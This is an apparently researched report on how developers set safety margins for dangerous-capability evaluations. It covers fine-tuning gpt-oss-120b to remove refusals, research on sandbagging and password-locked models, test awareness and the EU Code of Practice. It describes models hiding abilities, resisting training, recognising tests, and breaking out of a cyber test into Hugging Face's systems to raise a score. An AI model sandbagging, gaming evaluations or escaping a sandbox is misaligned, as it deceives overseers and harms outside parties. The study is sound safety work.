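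The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate on these prompts fell to nearly 0%, and its general abilities did not decline. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser better and gave it specialist data, including extra practice in laboratory troubleshooting, where it was furthest behind experts. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, with access to a command line and a browser. They blocked websites that contained solutions and kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

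OpenAI compared the results with o3, one of its strongest closed models, and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It did not fine-tune those three open-weight models for harm, so the comparison understates what an attacker could get from them.

### What the fine-tuning added

The paper shows most scores only in charts, but its text and the model card give the human baselines and describe the fine-tuned model's relative performance.

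| Test | Human baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | About 20% | Above the baseline, while the released model scored 0% because it refused |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong individual expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two baselines, about level with o3 |
| ProtocolQA: errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below the baseline and o3 |
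| Errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% | Below the baseline and o3 |
| Professional hacking challenges | None | Slightly better than before, but within the margin of error and below o3 |
| Attacks on simulated networks | None | 0% without hints, as for every model tested |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

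Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the browser, so the jump from zero on the long questions is weak evidence of how much new biology a model can learn from fine-tuning. The margin has to count both the gains from removing refusals and adding a browser and the gains from new learning, because an attacker benefits from either. But the two may change differently from one generation to the next. A newer model that refuses more reliably and knows more biology would show a larger jump when someone removes its refusals, even if fine-tuning had become no better at teaching new skills.

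In cybersecurity, neither source of improvement helped much. The original model never refused on these tests, and the fine-tuned one did not use its browser in 74% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning a promising approach too soon. Wallace and colleagues also tried training on another model's successful solutions and having the model choose among several next steps, but neither method added more than four points.

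Repeated attempts were a more plausible route. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code for flaws on a private computer might be able to make that many attempts, but doing so against a live system would probably attract attention.

A developer that measured uplift only in cybersecurity would have set much too small a safety margin for biology. The small cyber uplift may also be specific to gpt-oss, which OpenAI had already trained extensively as an agent. An attacker could have much more room to improve a model that had received less of this training.

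The model scored zero on the simulated networks before and after fine-tuning, so these tests could not reveal a small improvement. If fine-tuning had raised its chance of success tenfold, from 0.1% to 1% per attempt, the model would still have had about a 55% chance of failing every time in 60 attempts.

### Below o3, and therefore below High

OpenAI's policy has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021 in creating known biological or chemical threats. It reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews test results, concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b had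 not reached High in either area.

The comparison with o3 was central to the case. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and the fine-tuned model scored lower than o3 on almost every test. This is stronger evidence than the usual shortcut of passing a new model because it scores below an older one, since the researchers had first tried to bring the new model up to its full potential. However, the conclusion depends on whether OpenAI rated o3 correctly, and the comparison does not show how far below High either model was.

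In biology, o3 was probably close to the High threshold. METR (2025), which reviewed the fine-tuning method for OpenAI, described it that way and noted that o3 had exceeded expert baselines on three of four biology tests (the exception was ProtocolQA). OpenAI had also treated ChatGPT Agent, released less than three weeks before gpt-oss, as High in biology.

METR's main unresolved concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High, such as which expert baselines a model would have to exceed. The choice of baseline can decide the result, because on the multiple-choice laboratory test the models scored above the strong individual expert but below the experts' combined answers. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal biology thresholds in advance, but did not share them. Outsiders therefore know roughly what the fine-tuned model could do, but cannot calculate how much margin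 remained.

The outside review improved the measurement. After METR recommended further checks on ProtocolQA, OpenAI found that an earlier version had overestimated performance, corrected it and retested the models. It also added training data closer to that test. In total, it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations from METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, needed OpenAI's approval to publish, and could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days.

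OpenAI also considered whether gpt-oss would make open models significantly more dangerous than they already were. OpenAI concluded that it would not, because at least one existing open model scored about as well on most biology tests. At first, OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the work and strengthened the case for release, although gpt-oss itself had not become any safer.

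If developers judge each release only by its marginal risk, a series of small increases can take the industry past a threshold. For example, if the best open model can reach 48 points and each new release may exceed the previous best by 2, the sixth release can reach a threshold of 60. Wallace and colleagues warn of this and ask developers to consider absolute risk as well. Marginal risk is still relevant, since an attacker gains little from a model that is no better than one already available, but a low marginal risk is a poor reason to think that the existing models are safe.

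### What the measured uplift does not cover

Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on reinforcement learning and did not test whether further pretraining could restore biological knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out. They found indirect evidence that it would not easily improve the model's performance in biology, because gpt-oss did about as well there as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained on about twice as much biology-related data. But a later training method might get more capability from the same model.

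Better data could also raise the uplift. The researchers describe their training sets as fairly small and incomplete, and their hacking data contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple scaffolds, although other researchers had gotten better results by dividing a task among several agents. They did not test the smaller gpt-oss model or the effect of fine-tuning on AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's policy, where they considered capabilities far from High.

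The assumed budget doesn't cover some realistic cases. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for legitimate research and publishes the new weights. An attacker could then start from the improved version without paying for the retraining, and OpenAI's estimate would not apply to that version.

Uplift can change even if training methods stay the same. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (January 2026) that open models could recover about 40% of a capability gap by training on a stronger model's harmless outputs, and more when the stronger model was more capable. The uplift for gpt-oss may therefore depend on which other models exist, so the August 2025 figure could become too low as other developers release better ones.

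Applying the figure to a larger model is also risky. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, compared safeguarded and modified versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and found that the difference in dangerous capabilities grew with model size. That difference includes abilities that refusals had concealed, so its growth does not show that larger models learn more from fine-tuning. But a developer that had measured the difference on a small model and reused it for a large one would still have underestimated what an attacker could get.

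### When OpenAI cannot rule out a threshold

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it meets new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach. It promises "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether a risk is acceptable, but does not say how large they will be. As an example, it says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic took the same kind of precaution with Claude Opus 4.

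OpenAI applied this reasoning to the Critical threshold on 7 August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, an upcoming model. A model meets this threshold if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, concluded that Astra met it. In the meantime, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company required its strictest security for work on Astra and kept many tasks paused until they met the new standard.

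When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it considered all its released models well below the High level in cybersecurity. Thirteen months later it had a model at the Critical level. If open-weight models reach the same capabilities after a delay, a margin that looked comfortable in 2025 is weak evidence that the next release will have one.

The precaution is also much harder to apply to open weights, because OpenAI could not rely on refusals, monitoring or restricted access to make a High model safe to release. If OpenAI cannot rule out High after worst-case fine-tuning, the cautious choice is to keep the weights private. The release decision then depends heavily on a judgement whose criteria outsiders cannot see, made by a company that wants to release the model. It is also unclear from the finding that gpt-oss "did not reach" High how confidently OpenAI could rule it out.

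Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models are approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. It would help if the new version specified how far below High a fine-tuned model must score before OpenAI may publish its weights.

### When to repeat the study

If a developer matches the attacker's assumed budget, each repeat of the study for a new release would cost at least $1 million in computation and take weeks of specialist work. That cost is small compared with the severe harm at stake, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A $2 million study would be worth its cost if it had more than a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing $100 billion in damage.

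A new study is harder to justify for a model far from the threshold, because the result is unlikely to change the decision. Smaller developers would also find such a study harder to run. Two million dollars is almost half the estimated cost of training gpt-oss-120b, and few organisations have OpenAI's training software or its private biology data. A poorly executed study could give false reassurance by finding a small uplift only because the researchers were less skilled than an attacker.

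A developer could reserve the full study for models that might reach the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60 points and an earlier study found an uplift of 6. The developer first removes the new model's refusals, which takes relatively few resources, and tests it with good tools.

| New model's score without refusals | With the old uplift of 6 | With three times the old uplift | Sensible decision |
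|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 36 | 48 | Reuse the old figure |
| 46 | 52 | 64 | Repeat the study |
| 58 | 64 | 76 | Keep the weights private |

The factor of three is invented, and a developer would need evidence for its own choice. It could get some by applying new fine-tuning methods to an old model. If the uplift for gpt-oss-120b on the same tests had risen from 6 points to 12 in a year, the developer would know that its old allowance had become too small and roughly how fast the uplift was growing. Outsiders could do this too, since gpt-oss-120b is freely available and can run on a single 80-gigabyte chip, although fine-tuning it takes more hardware. If the result was bad, they could not recall the model, but they could warn the people who defend computer networks or screen orders for dangerous biological material.

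OpenAI's Preparedness Framework already allows a limited form of reuse. When OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model that is below the High capability threshold, the resulting model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have risen significantly. This is reasonable for minor updates to a model well below the threshold, but less so when the original was already close, because even a modest increase in capability could then carry the new model across it.

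Newer open-weight models leave less room for such an error. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August 2026 that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5. By then, OpenAI had rated another of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 was also trained and safeguarded differently from gpt-oss, so Z.ai would have little basis for assuming that fine-tuning could add no more capability than OpenAI measured in 2025.

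## Tests on models whose hidden abilities are known

OpenAI could measure how much its fine-tuning added to gpt-oss, but not how much ability its researchers had failed to bring out. Nobody knows an ordinary model's maximum ability, so a developer can't check whether its margin covers the whole elicitation gap.

Researchers get around this by building models with a hidden ability of known size. They train a model to do well at a task under one condition, for instance when the prompt contains a secret password, and badly otherwise. They then try to bring out the ability without the password and calculate

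**recovery = (score after elicitation − locked score) ÷ (unlocked score − locked score).**

If a model scores 25 when locked, 65 when unlocked and 57 after elicitation, then elicitation recovered 32 of the 40 hidden points, or 80%, and missed 8. A developer that relied on this method would need a margin of at least 8 points for a similar model.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 7 billion parameters to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The tasks included programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining faults in code.

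On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from. Training on one subject usually unlocked others too, even when each had its own password.

Demonstrations from a weaker model recovered only part of the hidden ability, no matter how many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which the company fine-tuned on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. For the same reason, a developer that uses an old model to bring out a new one's abilities may underestimate them.

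Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise good answers but no demonstrations. However, it can reinforce a good answer only if the model produces one. If a locked model succeeds on 10% of attempts, it has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. If it succeeds on 0.1%, the chance is less than 1%. Reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden programming ability but did worse in mathematics, where the locked model rarely found a correct solution.

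### What people can get and what the model might do

Redwood Research distinguishes two questions that these experiments bear on. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most a person could get from a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or giving it tools. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates what the model might do unprompted, if something in real use triggers behaviour it did not show in the test.

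Redwood Research's example for the human bound is a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which probably has more people and skill than all the lone-wolf terrorists who might misuse the model. But a model that holds back could fail for all 100 contractors and still use the ability later.

Fine-tuning can give a bound on the model itself, but Redwood Research's argument requires three things to be true:

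- If the model would hold back on the test tasks, it also holds back on the training tasks.
- The training signal penalises holding back, so the demonstrations or the graders have to be good enough.
- The training then removes the behaviour that it penalises.

The bound can be approximate. Redwood Research accepts that some underperformance may survive training, as long as a safety margin covers it. Later experiments show how each of the three conditions can fail, and therefore when the margin would need to be large.

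### Holding back on some tasks only

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., December 2025) describes a contest, run mainly by AISI, between two teams. A red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged by imitating a weaker model unless given a password, one on many kinds of task and the other only on hacking challenges. The other three were benign, though two of those had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

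The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified one model out of five correctly. It wrote that only one model was fit for release, but that model sandbagged the most broadly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. Some of the results below come from analysis after the contest.

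| Method | Broad sandbagger | Hacking-only sandbagger | Benign models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Little gain | 8 points on hacking | Sometimes gained more than the broad sandbagger |
| One correct demonstration of the same task | Full recovery | About 35 points, against a known gap of 13 | Sometimes gained, by 10 points on hard science questions in one case |
| One demonstration of a different task | Large gains on most tasks | Almost no gain on hacking | Some gains |
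| Training the model not to refuse | No gain | No gain | No gain |

The hacking-only model does not meet Redwood Research's condition about training tasks. It did not hold back on ordinary programming, so training it on demonstrations of ordinary programming had nothing to correct. A developer that fine-tuned only on harmless tasks, to avoid teaching dangerous ones, could miss a hidden ability for the same reason.

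The failure to detect sandbaggers matters less for a margin than it may seem, because a developer can fine-tune a model on the test's own kind of task and use the higher score, whether or not the model was holding back. But training can add more than the hidden amount, as the 35-point gain shows. The extra 22 points may have come from ordinary under-elicitation or new learning. Including them would make the estimate cautious, perhaps too cautious if no attacker could train the model.

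Taylor and colleagues' main contest had only one blue team and two sandbaggers, both built from the same Llama model. The result is good evidence that a careful team can be fooled, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often that happens.

### Models that resist the training

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Hofstätter and colleagues, compared prompting, fine-tuning and direct edits to a model's internal activity. The tests used password-locked models and "circuit-broken" ones, whose training disrupts their internal representations when the password is missing. According to later summaries, prompting could recover hidden knowledge in multiple-choice tests, but only fine-tuning worked for programming. The direct edits failed, and fine-tuning was the most reliable method.

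Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, tested whether a model could resist being fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to avoid good answers in one context and answer normally elsewhere. On a programming benchmark, it passed about 20% of test cases in the first context and about 65% when answering normally.

How well reinforcement learning recovered the hidden ability depended on how thoroughly the model had been trained to hold back. It doubled or tripled a lightly trained version's score but barely changed a heavily trained version's. In a biology test, two versions hid the same knowledge in different ways, and one version's score rose from 25%, the level expected from guessing, to over 50%, while the other's stayed flat.

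Supervised fine-tuning recovered the ability even in the heavily trained programming model, after about 100 training steps. The training examples came from a smaller model, and the researchers kept only the good ones. This qualifies the earlier finding about weak demonstrations, because a weaker model's best work can be enough if someone can identify it.

The biology experiment imitated OpenAI's reinforcement learning on gpt-oss. Jang and colleagues do not claim that gpt-oss resisted this training, but if a later open-weight model did, the same study could show a small uplift and miss most of the model's ability. Testers can guard against this by adding demonstrations to the training, where good ones exist.

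Safety margins set for older models may not hold for the most capable ones. Redwood Research notes that a model may be better than any human demonstrator or do best with methods no human would use. In one set of research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. Fine-tuning such an agent to work like a person could lower its score, and the tester might mistake the lower score for the agent's limit.

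### Editing the model's internal activity

Two studies from August 2026 revised the earlier conclusion that editing a model's internal activity fails to bring out hidden abilities. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) compared a model's internal activity when it answered honestly and when it held back. They found a direction along which the two states differed, then set the activity's position along that direction to the honest value while the model was holding back. Earlier attempts had usually pushed the activity along a direction by some amount, which often fails because the ability stays hidden until the position passes a threshold.

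On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, the edit recovered between 94% and 101% of the gap in multiple-choice scores, about as much as fine-tuning did. It also recovered 94% and 99% on two models released by Hofstätter and colleagues, but only 44% on a third. The edit failed on circuit-broken models, because they disrupt the activity again at later stages of the computation.

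Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) explain in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* why the edit's location matters. The model can recreate the intention to hold back if the edit comes too early, and has already settled on a wrong answer if it comes too late. An edit at one well-chosen layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. The edit failed at every layer of the circuit-broken models, but those recovered fully when the researchers replayed the internal record left by the password.

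Both methods need a condition in which the model is known to answer honestly, which an evaluator of an ordinary model may lack. Le and colleagues needed only two to five pairs of honest and dishonest answers to find the direction, so a few reliable examples might be enough. But the direction they found for a model prompted to hold back did not work on one that had learned to do so in fine-tuning. A 99% recovery rate for one kind of hiding is therefore a poor guide to the safety margin for another.

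### What changes when a model recognises the test

A safety margin set using models that could not tell a test from real use includes no allowance for a model that can. Models are getting better at telling the two apart. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. They report the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5.

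| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 0.80 | GPT-5.4: 0.83 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 0.76 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 0.87 |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 0.76 | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.89 |

The Anthropic comparison is less controlled than the others because Haiku is a smaller kind of model than Opus. The measurement also has its own elicitation gap, since questions that worked well on one model could understate another's awareness by up to 0.08, more than the difference between the two OpenAI models.

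Recognising a test when asked, thinking about it unasked and acting on it are three different things. Most of the evidence on the effects of this awareness concerns behaviour, such as whether a model deceives people or helps with misuse. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite experiments in which altering a model's internal sense of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour.

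Models can also suspect that they are being tested without writing it down. According to *claude mythos preview*, an outside summary of the system card, Anthropic's researchers found signs of this suspicion in Claude Mythos Preview's internal activity in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Counts of written remarks can also overstate how much suspicion has grown between models. Mythos Preview made such remarks about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6, but *Evaluation Awareness*, another summary, reports that Anthropic attributed this more to refusals and how the model phrased them than to a large change in its reasoning about tests.

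There is much less evidence that awareness lowers capability scores. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Awareness can also raise a score if a model uses it to cheat. Tan and colleagues cite an analysis of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of the company Hugging Face, apparently to get a higher score.

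The effect on a capability score depends on three quantities:

**points lost = r × h × d,**

where r is the share of test tasks that the model recognises, h is the share of those on which it holds back, and d is the number of points it would lose by holding back on everything. *EvalDetectBench* gives evidence about r. Experiments with locked models set h close to 1 on purpose. For ordinary models h may be close to zero, and then even perfect recognition costs nothing.

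Suppose, though, that d is 40 points and h is 0.5. An older model that recognises 20% of the tasks loses 4 points, while a newer one that recognises 80% loses 16. More thorough elicitation may not reveal the difference, because it also takes place in a test. Both models could score 42 in a basic test and 50 in a thorough one, so the developer would see an elicitation gap of 8 points for each. The older model's true ability would be 54 and the newer one's 66. With a threshold of 60 and a margin of 15, both would pass, because 42 plus 15 is 57, even though the newer model's true ability is above the threshold.

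### Whether training produces anything similar

Nobody has shown that ordinary training makes models hide abilities as systematically as a password lock does. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that its monitoring found no instances of sandbagging. Anthropic also ranks the model among the most capable it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Finding no sign of sandbagging in that reasoning is therefore less reassuring than it would have been for an older model.

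Developers can no longer safely assume, as Redwood Research once did, that models can barely reason their way to sandbagging. Jang and colleagues found that frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about avoiding good answers during training if they know enough about their situation, and do so more often when they discover the information themselves than when a prompt supplies it. The models had more trouble acting on this reasoning, so h may stay low for now, but a developer would have to keep checking it.

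Hidden ability can also arise without any strategy on the model's part. Taylor and colleagues mention shallow attempts to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and training that stops a model from openly refusing but not from quietly underperforming. These cases may resemble a password lock quite closely, since the model has simply learned to respond badly to certain prompts.

Abilities that a model hides strategically could be harder or easier to recover than those of a password-locked model, which follows a simple rule that its builders added late in training. When Greenblatt and colleagues built the lock into very small models from the start, recovering the ability took two to four times as much data. A strategic model might also adapt to attempts to elicit its abilities. But it might have to reason about when to hold back, and someone could notice that reasoning.

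Le and colleagues tested a somewhat more natural case. They used rewards, with no password, to train a model to fail whenever the wording suggested an evaluation, and they varied the wording so that the model had to learn the general idea. Its accuracy was 85% normally and 4% when the wording suggested an evaluation, and their edit recovered about 99% of the difference. Because the researchers still chose the reward, the result shows that training can produce this behavior but doesn't show whether it usually does.

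Redwood Research argues that training on good demonstrations should work whatever the reason a model underperforms, because "do not hold back" is simple for a model to learn. The experiments mostly support this. Supervised fine-tuning on good examples of the right task recovered much or all of the ability in password-locked models, in both of AISI's sandbaggers and in the models that resisted reinforcement learning. But researchers can only test recovery up to a level of ability they have already seen, so they can't build a locked model to test recovery of an ability that a model shows under no known condition.

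### Measuring the gap on each new model

Recovery rates vary with the model, the task and how the ability was hidden, so a developer has good reason to measure them again for each generation. AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments is a checklist for measuring them consistently. Researchers establish a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results and run a pilot study. They fix obvious failures, make sure the model can use its tools, and try prompting techniques that might help. They record both the methods that worked and those that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat the effort.

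The checklist also covers leaks between training and test data. In the auditing game, for example, most models, including benign ones, scored close to 100% at noughts and crosses after training on a single demonstration. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by copying the demonstrated moves. A developer that counted this as hidden ability would greatly overestimate the gap.

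AISI's checklist measures how much a method adds, but not how much it misses. A developer could estimate the shortfall by locking a copy of the new model and applying the same method to it, preferably with several kinds of lock. If the method recovered 95% of a 40-point gap in last year's model but only 80% of a same-sized gap in this year's, the allowance for what it misses would have to grow from 2 points to at least 8. Taylor and colleagues warn that abilities may be easier to elicit from locked models than from models that are really sandbagging, so even 8 points could be too few.

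## The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI set their own safety margins and could change them when they chose. In the European Union, a developer may now have to justify its margin to a regulator. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, requires a safety margin whenever a developer decides whether a model's risks are acceptable. The chapter lists what the margin should take into account, such as how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, but does not specify a number.

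### Who follows the Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms these models could cause. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that these duties currently apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and that the Act is vague about how to meet them. Independent experts wrote the Code to fill in the details.

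Signing the Code is voluntary. According to CSET, regulators will assume that a developer who adheres to it complies with the Act, which is a strong incentive to sign. But Samwald, Bengio and colleagues write in the Code itself (*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*) that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list. Developers that offer such models in the EU without signing must still comply with the Act and show their compliance in another way.

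The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before enforcement began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

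On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

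### What the margin must take into account

Under Measure 4.1, a developer divides each systemic risk into tiers, which work like capability thresholds. The tiers must be measurable, and they must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer then judges whether the risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must be appropriate for the risk and allow for limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas.

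| Area | The Code's examples | Matching term in the margin condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of the risk | Capability improvements after the assessment | Growth |
| The assessment itself | Under-elicitation, historical accuracy of similar assessments | Elicitation gap |
| Safeguards | People circumventing, disabling or subverting them | None |

The last row goes beyond the margin condition, which applies only while a developer argues that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Once the developer relies on safeguards instead, the margin has to allow for safeguard failures, such as the gap in Anthropic's classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months.

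The table has no separate row for fine-tuning uplift. The Code addresses it elsewhere by listing fine-tuning as an elicitation method and requiring safeguards that can withstand fine-tuning attacks.

In the Code's glossary, "including" introduces a required minimum, but the examples in Measure 4.1 follow "e.g.", which the glossary doesn't define. So although a developer has to consider the uncertainty of its assessments, it could argue that it did so even if it never checked how its earlier assessments turned out.

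### Comparing old forecasts with later results

The past accuracy of assessments is the part of Measure 4.1 that comes closest to recalibration. Suppose, using invented figures, that the capability threshold is 60 points and a developer released four models under a fixed margin of 10 points. The developer retested each model six months after its release with the best tools then available.

| Model | Score at release | Best score six months later | Gain |
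|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 32 | 7 |
| B | 31 | 40 | 9 |
| C | 36 | 49 | 13 |
| D | 40 | 56 | 16 |

The margin was too small for models C and D. Neither reached 60, so nothing went wrong, and the developer would not have noticed the error without retesting.

A fifth model now scores 42. Its estimated reach is 52 with the old margin, about 53 with the average past gain, and 58 with the largest past gain. But the gain has grown by about 3 points per model, so the next gain may be 19, which would put the fifth model at 61, over the threshold. The developer can therefore consult its record and still pass the model if it uses the average and ignores the trend. The Code doesn't specify which method to use, but the trend is the safer choice when the gain has risen with every generation.

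Such a record understates an old model's later gains if nobody keeps working on the model and retesting it after its release. The Code provides one source of evidence by requiring developers to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including the version with the fewest safeguards.

Measure 1.1 provides a second record to check, which is developers' forecasts of their own progress. For each risk with tiers, developers estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the Code, has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. If a developer's forecasts are well calibrated, a model should exceed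 the tier before the 10th-percentile date only about one time in ten. If this happens for three of a developer's four main risks, the developer has probably underestimated growth across all of them, and its margins are likely to be too small as well. The evidence is weaker than it would be if the four risks were independent, though, since one advance in training could make models exceed all four tiers early.

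### When a developer may reuse an old assessment

Before releasing a model, a developer has to complete a full risk assessment. Measure 1.2 lets the developer reuse any parts of the model's previous assessments that are "still appropriate". This is sensible for an analysis of how terrorists obtain materials, for example, which a new round of post-training doesn't change, but it is riskier for a measured elicitation gap.

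Appendix 2 also lets a developer rely on a different, older model if that model qualifies as a "safe reference model". The older model must either have passed a full assessment under the Code or have been on the market before 10 July 2025. The developer must also have enough information about it and no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A model released before that date can therefore serve as the reference even if nobody has applied the Code's margin to it.

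The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on all relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no difference, for instance in capabilities, safeguards or "affordances", that it could reasonably foresee raising the risk materially.

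Affordances include access to tools and computing power, so the last condition covers a new scaffold. Its list doesn't mention post-training but is open-ended. The developer must also add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model.

The benchmark condition alone might not catch a change that leaves ordinary benchmark scores flat, since Cybench could not distinguish Claude Opus 4.6 from Claude Mythos Preview. But because the condition covers "all" such benchmarks, Mythos Preview would have failed the condition on CyberGym, where it did clearly better. A smaller change could still be missed if the newer model gains more from a large token budget, because a light-weight benchmark with a small budget could show the two models as equal.

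The conditions then depend on what the developer knows and can foresee. If it has trained the new model to make better use of long attempts, it has good reason to expect a difference. But general training can add abilities the developer didn't plan, as it did with Mythos Preview. The conditions would work much better if they required the developer to run both models at a large budget and compare how much each gains.

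Wrongly classifying a model as similarly safe is hard to correct because the classification removes many of the checks that could reveal the mistake. The developer no longer has to arrange outside evaluations before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the model counts as similarly safe for every risk, its six-monthly report updates stop too. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

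Small increases could also add up if each new model becomes the reference for the next, as can happen when developers judge open-weight releases by marginal risk. The appendix doesn't clearly rule this out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines can have this "boiling frog" effect. Developers could avoid it by always comparing new models with the last one that was fully assessed.

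### When a developer has to look again

Measure 1.3 requires a developer to review its whole framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model, or sooner if it has reason to believe the framework has become inadequate. One such reason is a material change in how it develops models, but only if the developer can foresee that the change will make a model's risks unacceptable. Another is a material change in a model's capabilities, which would cover a surprise like Mythos Preview. The review must also consider how the developer expects to build models over the following year.

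A year is a long time between reviews because, if the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold in that time. The rules for individual models work on a shorter timescale and are more useful for safety margins.

Developers send the AI Office a Model Report for each model, with details of the safety margin. Under Measure 7.2, they also describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case that the model's risks are acceptable would no longer hold. A developer might write that its case fails if a new scaffold adds more than 10 points to the model's score. Under Measure 7.6, it has to update the report if such a condition occurs, or if the model changes materially through further post-training, additional tools or more inference computation. These changes are the main ways an old margin becomes too small. Developers may also have to update the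 report when evaluation methods improve.

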